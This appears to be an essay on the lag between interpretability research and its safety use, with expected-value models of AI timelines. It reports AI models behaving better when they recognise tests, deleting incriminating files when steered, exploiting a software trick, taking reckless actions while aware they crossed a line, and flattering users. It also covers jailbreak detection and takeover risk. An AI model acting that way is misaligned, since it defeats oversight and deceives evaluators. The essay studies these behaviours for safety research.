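None of these cases shows scientists doing open-ended discovery to a deadline. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission at a chemistry research institute and Fleming discovered penicillin in a hospital laboratory, both before the war, and the groundwork for mRNA vaccines was spread over half a century. The people in charge of American wartime research concentrated on applied work because they thought the time for basic research is before a crisis. Gross and Sampat quote James Conant, deputy to the OSRD's head, Vannevar Bush, as saying that in an emergency "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

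Bush went further in the 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, which the US National Science Foundation has reissued (NSF (2023)). Bush wrote that basic research "ceases to be basic if immediate results are expected". This is true by definition, so it can't be evidence about what a deadline does. Even if a crash programme discovered something fundamental, the work would no longer count as basic. Bush was also trying to persuade the government to pay for basic research in peacetime.

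Scientists working to a deadline did learn important new things about plutonium and implosion. But in both cases they could state the question in advance, such as whether plutonium would split, and would recognise the answer when they saw it. Urgency seems able to speed up this kind of directed discovery, at least where existing theory is good enough to suggest what to look for. Asking whether a model behaves worse when it doesn't think it is being tested is closer to those questions than asking how a network works, which is much vaguer.

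The sample is also biased towards success, because people remember the crash programmes that worked. Gross and Sampat list failed crisis programmes among the topics that still need study. The search for an HIV vaccine would be a good place to start. By 2020, decades of urgent work had not produced one, although that work contributed a good deal to the COVID-19 vaccines.

### The same stages for neural networks

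At the first stage, someone who studies a neural network has advantages that no physicist or biologist has had. They can read and change any internal value, rerun the network on the same input with everything else held fixed, and make as many identical copies as they like. If the developer has published the network's parameters, another team can download them and repeat the experiment the same day. A biologist repeating an experiment on patients has to find new patients, who will differ from the first in ways nobody recorded.

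Full access to a network's activity makes it much quicker to check an idea, but probably only somewhat quicker to come up with the right one. In 1934, physicists in Rome were splitting uranium nuclei without knowing it, and it took years for someone to interpret their measurements correctly. A researcher with a complete record of a network's activity could be in the same position, with billions of numbers to look through instead of a few radioactive residues.

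The second stage should be short because researchers who work on interpretability for safety reasons already have a list of uses. For example, they would recognize the value of a reliable way to detect deception without a 34-year delay.

Interpretability may be waiting for other tools and knowledge, though this is hard to judge from inside the field. Sparse autoencoders drew on ideas from the 1990s, but nobody could apply them to large language models until such models existed. The field might now be missing computing power, which money can buy, or a concept, such as a better account of the basic units of a network's computation. The historical cases don't show how long it would take to find such a concept.

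Interpretability compares most favourably with earlier cases in how much has to be built. Most of the money for the atomic bomb went into plants that had to exist before there was anything to test, and penicillin needed new kinds of tank. An interpretability method is mostly code. Running it constantly on a large model could be expensive, and that expense has to be weighed against the benefit, but it shouldn't take a decade to arrange.

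Interpretability methods don't go through clinical trials either, so a company can use a method in a safety audit as soon as it appears to work, as Anthropic did with its steering vector. Skipping trials removes the largest block of time from most rows of the table, but it also removes a way to identify failures. About 90% or more of vaccine candidates fail somewhere in development, and developers find out which ones through trials. If interpretability methods fail at anywhere near that rate, people will learn about the failures later than they would with trials, possibly after they have relied on the method.

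Researchers can set their own tests for narrow purposes. They can score a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity, on examples where they know the answer. They can also train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether a method finds it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. There is no agreed test for full understanding. The Oxford team knew by the next morning that penicillin worked, but someone who claimed to have explained a whole network would have no similar way to convince a sceptic, because an explanation can fit every case anyone has tried and still fail on a new one. Ambitious interpretability could therefore get stuck at the testing stage even without a regulator to delay it.

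Uptake depends on where the researcher works. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that Conant thought the basic problem of wartime science was to connect the laboratory with the factory and the battlefront. At a company that trains its own models, the interpretability team may work in the same building as the people who decide on a release. Outsiders are much worse off because companies generally keep the parameters of their strongest models private. An academic can query such a model but can't look inside it, so they have to study a weaker one and hope the results carry over.

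Interpretability faces a delay that the older sciences did not. A language model may have a successor within months, and a painstaking description of the old model's circuits may not apply to the new one. The uranium nucleus, by contrast, was the same in 1945 as in 1938, and *E. coli* still had its repeats when biologists finally understood them. How much the turnover of models matters depends on how similar successive models are inside, which interpretability researchers would have to find out.

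Vaccine researchers partly solved a version of this problem. The Oxford group behind one of the COVID-19 vaccines had been preparing for an unknown "Disease X" and had already tried a general vaccine design on MERS. When the new virus appeared, the group had to change the target but could keep most of the rest. On a short timeline, an interpretability method that researchers can easily rerun on the next model would likewise be much more useful than an equally deep account of one model that is about to go out of use.

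The historical delays from factories, trials and approval mostly do not apply to interpretability. The table gives a rough idea of how much time that might save. If each treatment had gone into use as soon as it was ready for research in people, the totals of 18 to 49 years would have fallen to between 0 and 17. But those totals leave out the years before someone had a definite treatment to test. Those early years made up most of the lag for the laser and for CRISPR, and money and urgency have shortened them least.

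## How quickly have interpretability findings come into use?

Two interpretability methods took about two years to go from early trials on language models to the safety audit of a commercial model. A much older method now helps monitor models that the public uses. Researchers still cannot give a complete account of how a network works, the most ambitious goal, even for some networks with a few hundred parameters.

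These lags, like the laser's, depend on the dates one picks. A reasonable count starts when researchers first tried a method on neural networks in roughly its present form and ends when someone first used it on a model that a company had released or was about to release.

### Sparse autoencoders

It is hard to read a network one neuron at a time, because a typical neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this. The autoencoder takes the list of numbers *x* that describes a model's activity at one point and computes a much longer list of feature strengths,

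*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activity as *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*. Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to make

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once, so most features are zero on any given text.

In 2023 researchers used sparse autoencoders to find many readable features in small language models, and expectations rose quickly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped to translate any internal activity into understandable terms. In 2024 its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on the autoencoders. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether its hope was justified. It was measuring the error in reconstructing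 a model's activity from a given number of active features, but nobody knew how small that error had to be before the features could be trusted.

The team then tried the method on a practical problem, detecting prompts from users who intend harm (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Some of these prompts included a "jailbreak", extra text meant to get round a model's refusals. The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. One classifier was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in *x* and checks whether it passes a threshold. The others used only a few autoencoder features. The researchers expected these to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier with few inputs is less able to fit chance patterns in its training data.

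The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single feature could not fit even the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the reconstruction *x̂* instead of *x*, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded information that mattered.

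Other groups reported poor results on steering and on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Smith and colleagues didn't consider any single failure decisive, but were more worried that successes were so rare. If sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should have been easy to find tasks where they beat simple methods. The team lowered the priority of the research within two years of the 2023 results. Doubts were still serious enough in 2026 that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method beats random baselines.

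Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding things that nobody was looking for. Researchers supervised by Google DeepMind's team came across features that were active when a model knew facts about the person or thing named in a prompt. By changing the strength of those features, they could make the model invent answers or say that it didn't know the answer to an easy question. Features also exposed a flaw in Smith and colleagues' data, in which harmful and harmless prompts differed in trivial ways, such as ending in a bracket. Even this advantage may be small, because *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at exposing such flaws.

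### Probes

The linear probe that beat the autoencoders is a much older idea. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described probes for neural networks in 2016, as a way to find out what information each layer holds. For years people used them mostly for this kind of research. Running a probe takes very little extra compute, because the model has already computed *x* and the probe adds only one weighted sum. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well probes worked and expected that companies could use them straight away to watch for unsafe behaviour.

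In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that probes for detecting misuse were running on versions of Gemini open to the public. Probes trained on short inputs had often failed on long ones, a serious weakness that the researchers had to deal with first. The lag from 2016 was about ten years, but getting probes ready did not take all of that time. Until language models could give real help with something like a cyberattack, nobody needed a low-compute way to detect requests for such help.

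Probes come closest to being a reliable interpretability method, but each one detects only a property chosen in advance and needs labelled examples of it. Those examples are easy to collect for harmful requests and much harder for deception. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss real strategic deception.

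### Steering a model that recognises tests

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, in which Anthropic partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, is the best-documented case of a quick payoff. The team wrote pairs of short prompts that differed in one idea, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The steering vector *v* was the model's activity at the end of one prompt minus its activity at the end of the other. During the tests, the team replaced the activity *x* at every token (a word or part of a word) with

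*x* − *αv*,

where *α* sets the strength. If *α* was too small nothing changed, and if it was too large the model produced nonsense, so the team tuned it by hand.

According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model, the team tried 14 steering vectors, ten from sparse autoencoder features and four from pairs of prompts. The main test had 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, the model commented in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none. Every vector made those comments rarer. Most vectors raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero, and the most effective reached 8–9%.

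The well-known figure of about 8% is the highest of 14 results on one test and amounts to eight or nine scenarios. Steering produced one or a few bad actions in 50 trials on a test of research sabotage, and none on a test about financial crimes. Even with the most effective steering vector, the model misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the main scenarios. According to Google DeepMind, the evaluation broke and interpretability researchers fixed it. Anthropic concluded more cautiously that the model's good behaviour was partly due to recognising tests and partly genuine.

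Steering might also have caused the misbehaviour in some way other than by hiding the test. Ten random feature directions produced no bad actions, so disturbing the model is probably not enough to explain the misbehaviour. However, the team matched the strength of those directions to the autoencoder features, not to the prompt-pair vectors, whose strengths varied. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, so the control fits the main result less well than it fits the others. Anthropic could not rule out that the vectors also represented good or bad conduct, but thought this unlikely because the prompts mentioned neither. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it, and the team wondered whether steering had just impaired its reasoning.

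Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering vectors here, despite the effort the field had put into them. That conclusion fits the main test but understates what the autoencoders contributed to the audit. The team used them to find features that had become more active on misalignment tests during training, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content". In a separate experiment with long simulated conversations, suppressing that feature was one of the two interventions that brought out several kinds of bad behaviour.

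Researchers were steering language models with vectors from pairs of prompts by 2023, about two years before the method was used in this audit. This particular use could hardly have come sooner, because before 2025 people had seen only minor signs that models recognised when they were being tested.

### What happened to these methods in 2026

Anthropic has kept examining the internals of its models before release. In April 2026, it again tested whether suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's internal signs of test awareness would change the model's behaviour, according to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Sparse autoencoders were useful again. When an early version of the model found and exploited a software trick, features labelled for backdoors and malware became active, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card. In June, Anthropic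 reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included an analysis of model internals in its discussion of how far to trust the alignment tests.

One of the newer tools went into use before its inventors published it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another copy to rebuild the activity from the description. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. The description can still be false, so the team checked its findings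 by other methods. The paper came out in May 2026, but Anthropic had already used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without mentioning it. The auditors of Mythos Preview also used the tool in April and found the same thing in about 6.5% of the turns they examined. Measured from publication, the payoff lag is negative, so the publication date is a poor starting point for measuring the lag of research done inside a company.

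Steering has also reached a released product. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it listed steering vectors among the methods it might use to weaken the model's help with building advanced AI. Anthropic did not tell users when this happened and changed the policy after complaints, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts.

Test awareness is still not a solved problem. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (November 2026), cheema examined the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators using interpretability tools had found strong signs that test awareness shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are shares of whole transcripts and were scored differently, so they cannot be compared with the 6.5%. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour,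 or in which direction, which the 2025 steering experiment had tried to measure. If a method is reliable, one would expect the next audit to repeat the measurement routinely.

### Circuits

The best-known circuit from 2022 is the one that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to finish a sentence like "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the answer, "Ann", to 26 attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. Some heads detect that one name appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name. This explains roughly what each head does, but it explains little about the almost 200,000 weights inside each one.

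In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) analyzed circuits at the level of single weights by training a different kind of model at OpenAI. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance.

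The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections in total. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another detects whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the closing mark belongs. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, but it mostly failed when they removed only the circuit.

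They also used a circuit in another model to predict a mistake. The model tracked how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average and make the model get the depth wrong, and it did. Longer lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram, because the prediction could easily have failed.

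The 12 nodes and the 26 heads aren't directly comparable, since a node here is a single neuron or channel and the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues made a fairer comparison with ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and the circuits in their own models were about 16 times smaller. But their models were specially trained and are so inefficient that the researchers doubt they will ever match the strongest systems. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also still a problem. The team spent about a day on each circuit it worked out by hand, and it had picked those circuits because they looked simple.

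The team had early results on linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary one, but the gap between the two is still wide. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a large share of the weights in sparse models could be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. In three years, researchers went from a rough account of a small ordinary model to a precise account of a model built to be explained. Neither project was intended to inform a safety decision.

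### AlgZoo

The hardest payoff, near-complete understanding, has its clearest test in ARC's *AlgZoo*. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, and in January 2026 it released a set of networks with between eight and 1,408 parameters. The ones it has studied longest read *n* numbers in turn and have to report the position of the second largest. They keep *d* internal values *h*, which start at zero and change with each new number *x*:

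*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*Ah*ₜ + *ux*ₜ).

After the last number, the network multiplies *h* by another table of weights, *C*, to get a score for each position.

ARC has a stricter standard for explaining a network than most researchers do. The explanation should let someone work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on many examples. For a network with ten parameters, ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured. By ARC's count, the calculation required checking around 40 bits of information about the weights. That is plausibly no more than training had used to select them, and by that standard ARC considers the network fully understood.

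The calculation went through every region of inputs in which the network behaves as a linear formula. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so the approach soon becomes infeasible. ARC found enough approximate symmetries to more or less explain a network with 32 parameters, which is right 98.5% of the time. It could not explain the next network it worked hard on, which has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time.

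ARC learned something about the larger network, which has 16 internal neurons. Five of them mostly track the largest number so far, in some cases with one number left out. This is sensible because leaving out the largest number reveals the second largest. ARC built a network by hand that uses this strategy throughout and is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of its own design. It also has no way to track the errors in its approximations. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by trying random examples, and thinks full understanding would be harder still.

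A model with a billion parameters is more than two million times larger than the one ARC could not fully explain. This comparison may exaggerate the difficulty, since a network with only 16 neurons has to use each one heavily, and parts of a large model might be more neatly organized. But language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover computations like these.

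### The dated record

The table gives the latest date by which each method was in use, so some of the lags may really be shorter.

| Method | Start of the count | In use by | Lag | Payoff so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023, readable features in language models | 2025, audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 years | Informed particular safety audits |
| Steering vectors | 2023, steering with pairs of prompts | 2025, the same audit | 2 years | Informed particular safety audits |
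| Probes | 2016, first described for neural networks | January 2026, misuse detection on Gemini | 10 years | Close to a reliable method for narrow questions |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026, publication | April 2026, audit of Claude Mythos Preview | Below zero | Informed particular safety audits |
| Circuits | 2022, the 26 heads in GPT-2 small | No safety use of the circuits described above | 4 years so far | None of the three |
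| Complete explanations | January 2026, AlgZoo | No use yet | Under a year so far | Near-complete understanding of up to 32 parameters |

### The dispute over the track record

In the May 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort to explain AI systems through their internal mechanisms had produced little insight into how those systems behave. Google DeepMind's interpretability team partly agrees, and says it has been disappointed by the progress of ambitious research, including its own.

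In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University (2025) answers sceptics of the field by pointing to cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network relied on, and used it to design one of the best image classifiers of its day. The discovery of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text, influenced new language model designs such as H3 about a year later. Researchers also noticed that vision models were storing information in unimportant patches of an image, and improved the models by giving them spare tokens to use instead.

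These payoffs were real and quick, but they made models more capable, which is not what people worried about safety are waiting for. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that revealed the problem in advance or suggested how to fix it. Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that the field still had no success story of this kind in safety.

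Anthropic published its audit of Sonnet 4.5 the following month. Whether the audit was the missing success story depends on how interpretability is defined. Google DeepMind's team admires the project but says it was not interpretability in the strict sense, because the researchers used a steering vector to control the model, not to understand it. Hendrycks could agree without changing his position. He co-wrote a 2023 paper on "representation engineering", which reads and steers models through directions in their activity without explaining the underlying mechanism. Probes and steering vectors fit that description well.

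The critics therefore have a strong case about mechanisms, since the methods that came into use fastest mostly work without an understanding of them. But their complaint does not apply to all research on model internals. Researchers use sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders to try to find out what a model represents, and auditors have used both to learn something about a model that its outward behaviour did not reveal.

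### Why quick successes say little about the harder payoffs

Except for probes, every method in the table is less than five years old, so none could have shown a longer lag. Project Hindsight's window of about 20 years similarly excluded lags longer than that. A young field's record can't include payoffs that take decades, even if they will eventually come.

The record so far fits very different forecasts. Suppose someone thinks near-complete understanding will arrive either ten or fifty years after the circuit work of 2022, with equal probability. In both cases, the first four years would probably bring some useful partial tools and no full explanation of a large model. If the evidence is about equally probable either way, the odds should stay close to even. The precise circuits of 2025 might favour the shorter wait a little, while ARC's trouble with a 432-parameter model might be evidence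 for the longer one.

The easy and hard payoffs may need different kinds of progress, which makes it less safe to extrapolate from one to the other. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. They think the successes so far came from the clear structure and that there has been little progress on the rest. An auditor can often ignore the messy part, but someone who wants to rule out every hidden problem has to understand it too, and could find that the work slows as less of the clear structure is left to find.

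A more direct measure would be the size of the largest fully explained network, and how fast that size increases. By ARC's strict standard, the largest had 32 parameters in January 2026, but one figure is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

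## How much does a short timeline reduce the value of slow research?

Nobody knows how long a near-complete understanding of a large network will take, but it is still possible to work out how much a given delay should count against a project. Suppose a project produces nothing until it finishes, *L* years from now. Its result is worth *V* if transformative AI has not yet arrived, and nothing if it has. If transformative AI is *T* years away, the project's expected value is

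*V* × P(*T* > *L*),

the value of the result times the chance that it comes in time.

The simplest forecast to put into this formula is an exponential distribution. It assumes that if transformative AI has not arrived by a given year, its chance of arriving in the next one is always the same. With a median of *m* years,

P(*T* > *L*) = 2^(−*L*/*m*),

so a project loses half its expected value for every *m* years it takes. The table shows the chance of finishing in time for three lags, the longest being the 24-year median from the study of much-cited medical treatments. The figures illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates for any real project.

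| Forecast | 2-year project | 10-year project | 24-year project | How many times more the 24-year project must be worth than the 2-year one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 years | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 21 |
| Median of 20 years | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| Equal chance that either forecast is right | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 3.6 |

For someone who gives the two medians equal weight, the answer is 3.6. That is well below the midpoint of 21 and 2, about 12, because the right thing to average is the chance of finishing in time. About 92% of the 24-year project's expected value comes from the possibility that the 20-year median is right, since the project is almost worthless if the five-year median is right.

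The formula accounts for delay but not for labour. That is reasonable when a researcher makes a finding and other people take decades to find a use for it, as in the 43 years between Einstein's work and the laser. But the formula overstates the value of slow research if someone has to work on the project for all 24 years, because that person could have completed twelve two-year projects instead. The slow project would then have to be worth about 84 times as much as one quick project if the median timeline is five years, and about 18 times as much if it is 20 years, assuming the twelfth quick project is as useful as the first.

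### What forecasters expect now

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave some of the later dates. Its milestone was a commercial AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected the system in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

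Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of the chance that AI will be able to do every office job: about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A ten-year project that starts now therefore has a better than 80% chance of finishing before AI reaches that point, and a 24-year project has about a 60% chance. These figures overstate the chance that slow research finishes in time if the dangerous decisions come earlier.

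Many people who work on AI safety watch for an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research and development (R&D). One participant in a 2026 debate about timelines gave it a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. An exponential forecast with a five-year median gives 29% and 50% for the same periods, so the first row of the table is close to that participant's view, at least for the next few years.

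Several forecasts moved sharply earlier in November 2026, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If a project has to finish before the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, even a two-year project that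 starts now will probably be too late.

The evidence behind this is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating to the Superhuman AI Researcher and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but they relied heavily on figures from a single company. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration this large by November at less than 4%. That is a good reason to revise the forecast, but also to be wary of a narrow range of dates from the same model.

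Others drew stronger conclusions from METR's report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

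The sceptics have two good points. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines often expect a separate bottleneck after that, such as the time it takes to collect data in other fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular extrapolations of how long a task AI can complete with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

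The panel's later dates also need some adjustment. The survey closed six months before METR's report, and its participants belong to groups that have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The panel's milestone covers every office occupation, so the errors on mathematics and benchmarks may be weaker evidence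 about it than they seem.

### Why a median is not enough

These forecasts are too far apart to rely on just one. Slow research keeps some of its value as long as there is a moderate chance that transformative AI is a long way off. If someone gives the panel's experts a quarter of the weight and assumes that transformative AI comes before 2050 in all the other forecasts, a 24-year project still has about a 15% chance of finishing in time. It would then need to be worth at most seven times as much as a two-year project to be as good a bet.

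Individual forecasters are often unsure too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the November update, is well known for expecting AI to advance quickly. Earlier in 2026, his median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave about a 24% chance that such AI would arrive after the start of 2037 and at least a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. An exponential distribution with a four-year median gives only about 15% and 1.6% for the same periods. Two people could therefore share a 2030 median and disagree more than sixfold about the value of a 24-year project.

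Forecasters usually report the date when AI is most likely to arrive, or the date by which they give it an even chance of arriving. Someone planning slow research needs to know how likely AI is to arrive much later than that. A shift in the median from 2030 to 2028 could halve the value of a 24-year project or hardly affect it, depending on whether the probability that moved to earlier dates came from the 2050s or the early 2030s.

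### What if the project isn't all or nothing?

Few projects produce nothing until the day they finish. If parts of the result arrive at different times, each part has its own lag, and the expected value is the sum

*v*₁ × P(*T* > *L*₁) + *v*₂ × P(*T* > *L*₂) + …

Suppose a tenth of a 24-year project's value arrives after two years instead of at the end. With a median timeline of five years, this triples the project's expected value, and about 70% of the new total comes from that early tenth. With a 20-year median, the increase is only about 11%. People with shorter timelines should therefore care more about what a slow project produces early on.

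Sparse autoencoders are an early result of basic research, and auditors were using them within two years. But to make a fair comparison, we have to ask whether a project aimed directly at auditing would have produced something better. Linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts, which is a reason to think that it sometimes would.

Lags are also uncertain, which improves the chance that slow research finishes in time. The middle half of the lags in the medical study ran from 14 to 44 years. If the median timeline is five years, a project equally likely to take 14 or 44 years has about a 7% chance of finishing in time, almost all of it from the 14-year outcome. That is twice the chance of a project certain to take 24 years, even though the uncertain project's average lag is five years longer. A researcher with short timelines could therefore reasonably choose an open-ended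 project that will probably take decades if it has a real chance of a quick breakthrough.

Defenders of open-ended research often argue that *V* itself could be enormous. The laser and CRISPR both began with research that had no such use in view, and a method that could rule out hidden problems in any network might be worth far more than 21 improved probes. The trouble is that nobody can check *V* in advance, so a large enough guess will justify any project. The guess needs a chance of success, *p*, beside it:

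*p* × *V* × P(*T* > *L*).

About one in 20 of the promising medical findings from around 1980 led to a licensed treatment. If a slow project had the same odds and a quick one were certain to work, the required factor would rise from 21 to more than 400. Quick projects also fail, so the actual increase depends on the ratio of the two success rates. Anyone who justifies a project by the size of its payoff should also give its probability of success.

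A slow project may also lose value because AI changes before it finishes. A 24-year project needs a long timeline to finish, but a long timeline also gives developers more chances to replace today's kind of network.

The last assumption is that research becomes worthless once transformative AI arrives. Suppose instead that it keeps a share *r* of its value, which makes the expected value

*V* × [P(*T* > *L*) + *r* × P(*T* ≤ *L*)].

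With a five-year median, setting *r* at 5% cuts the required factor from 21 to about nine, and setting it at 20% cuts the factor to 3.5. The large difference between quick and slow research therefore depends on *r* being very close to zero.

There are reasons to think *r* is small. If AI systems seize control from people, better interpretability afterwards may help nobody. If things go well, AI systems may redo or finish the work so quickly that a human head start hardly matters. The case for a larger *r* is strongest in an intermediate case, where AI can do research but people still have to decide which systems to trust. A half-finished theory could be quite valuable then, especially if that period lasts for years.

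### Should short timelines get extra weight?

So far the payoff from success has been the same whenever transformative AI arrives, but it probably should depend on the timing. Leverage is the difference that effort makes if a given timeline is correct. A project's value is the sum of its leverage on each timeline, weighted by the probability of that timeline.

People who give short timelines extra weight argue that each person's work counts for more if AI arrives soon, because few others will have had time to work on the problem. The danger may also be greater if AI arrives quickly, so there would be more risk to reduce. The near future is easier to plan for, since the systems and companies involved will probably resemble today's. And if AI takes longer than expected, people who prepared for a short timeline can move to slower projects, whereas someone in the second year of a 24-year project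 has little to offer if AI arrives then.

That last argument, about switching later, is the most serious for basic research, and it is fairly strong for a single delay. With a 20-year median, starting a 24-year project five years late reduces its expected value by only 16%. But someone who finds the argument convincing today may find it just as convincing in two years, when there will be another urgent project to finish first. Under an exponential forecast the median wait never gets shorter, so the slow project might never begin.

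Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replied to the case for extra weight in January. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared three dates for the full automation of AI R&D: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its main point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. For a project of this kind,

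leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Arguments for focusing on short timelines usually concern only the reduction in risk. Two people at Forethought also estimated how valuable the future would be if AI takeover were avoided, by multiplying rough probabilities of avoiding other disasters, such as a tiny group seizing power or society locking in bad values. Their estimate was 30–50% higher for the 2035 timeline than for the 2027 one, mainly because they thought a rapid change in 2027 would make an extreme concentration of power more likely. On these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do as much good as cutting it by up to about 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

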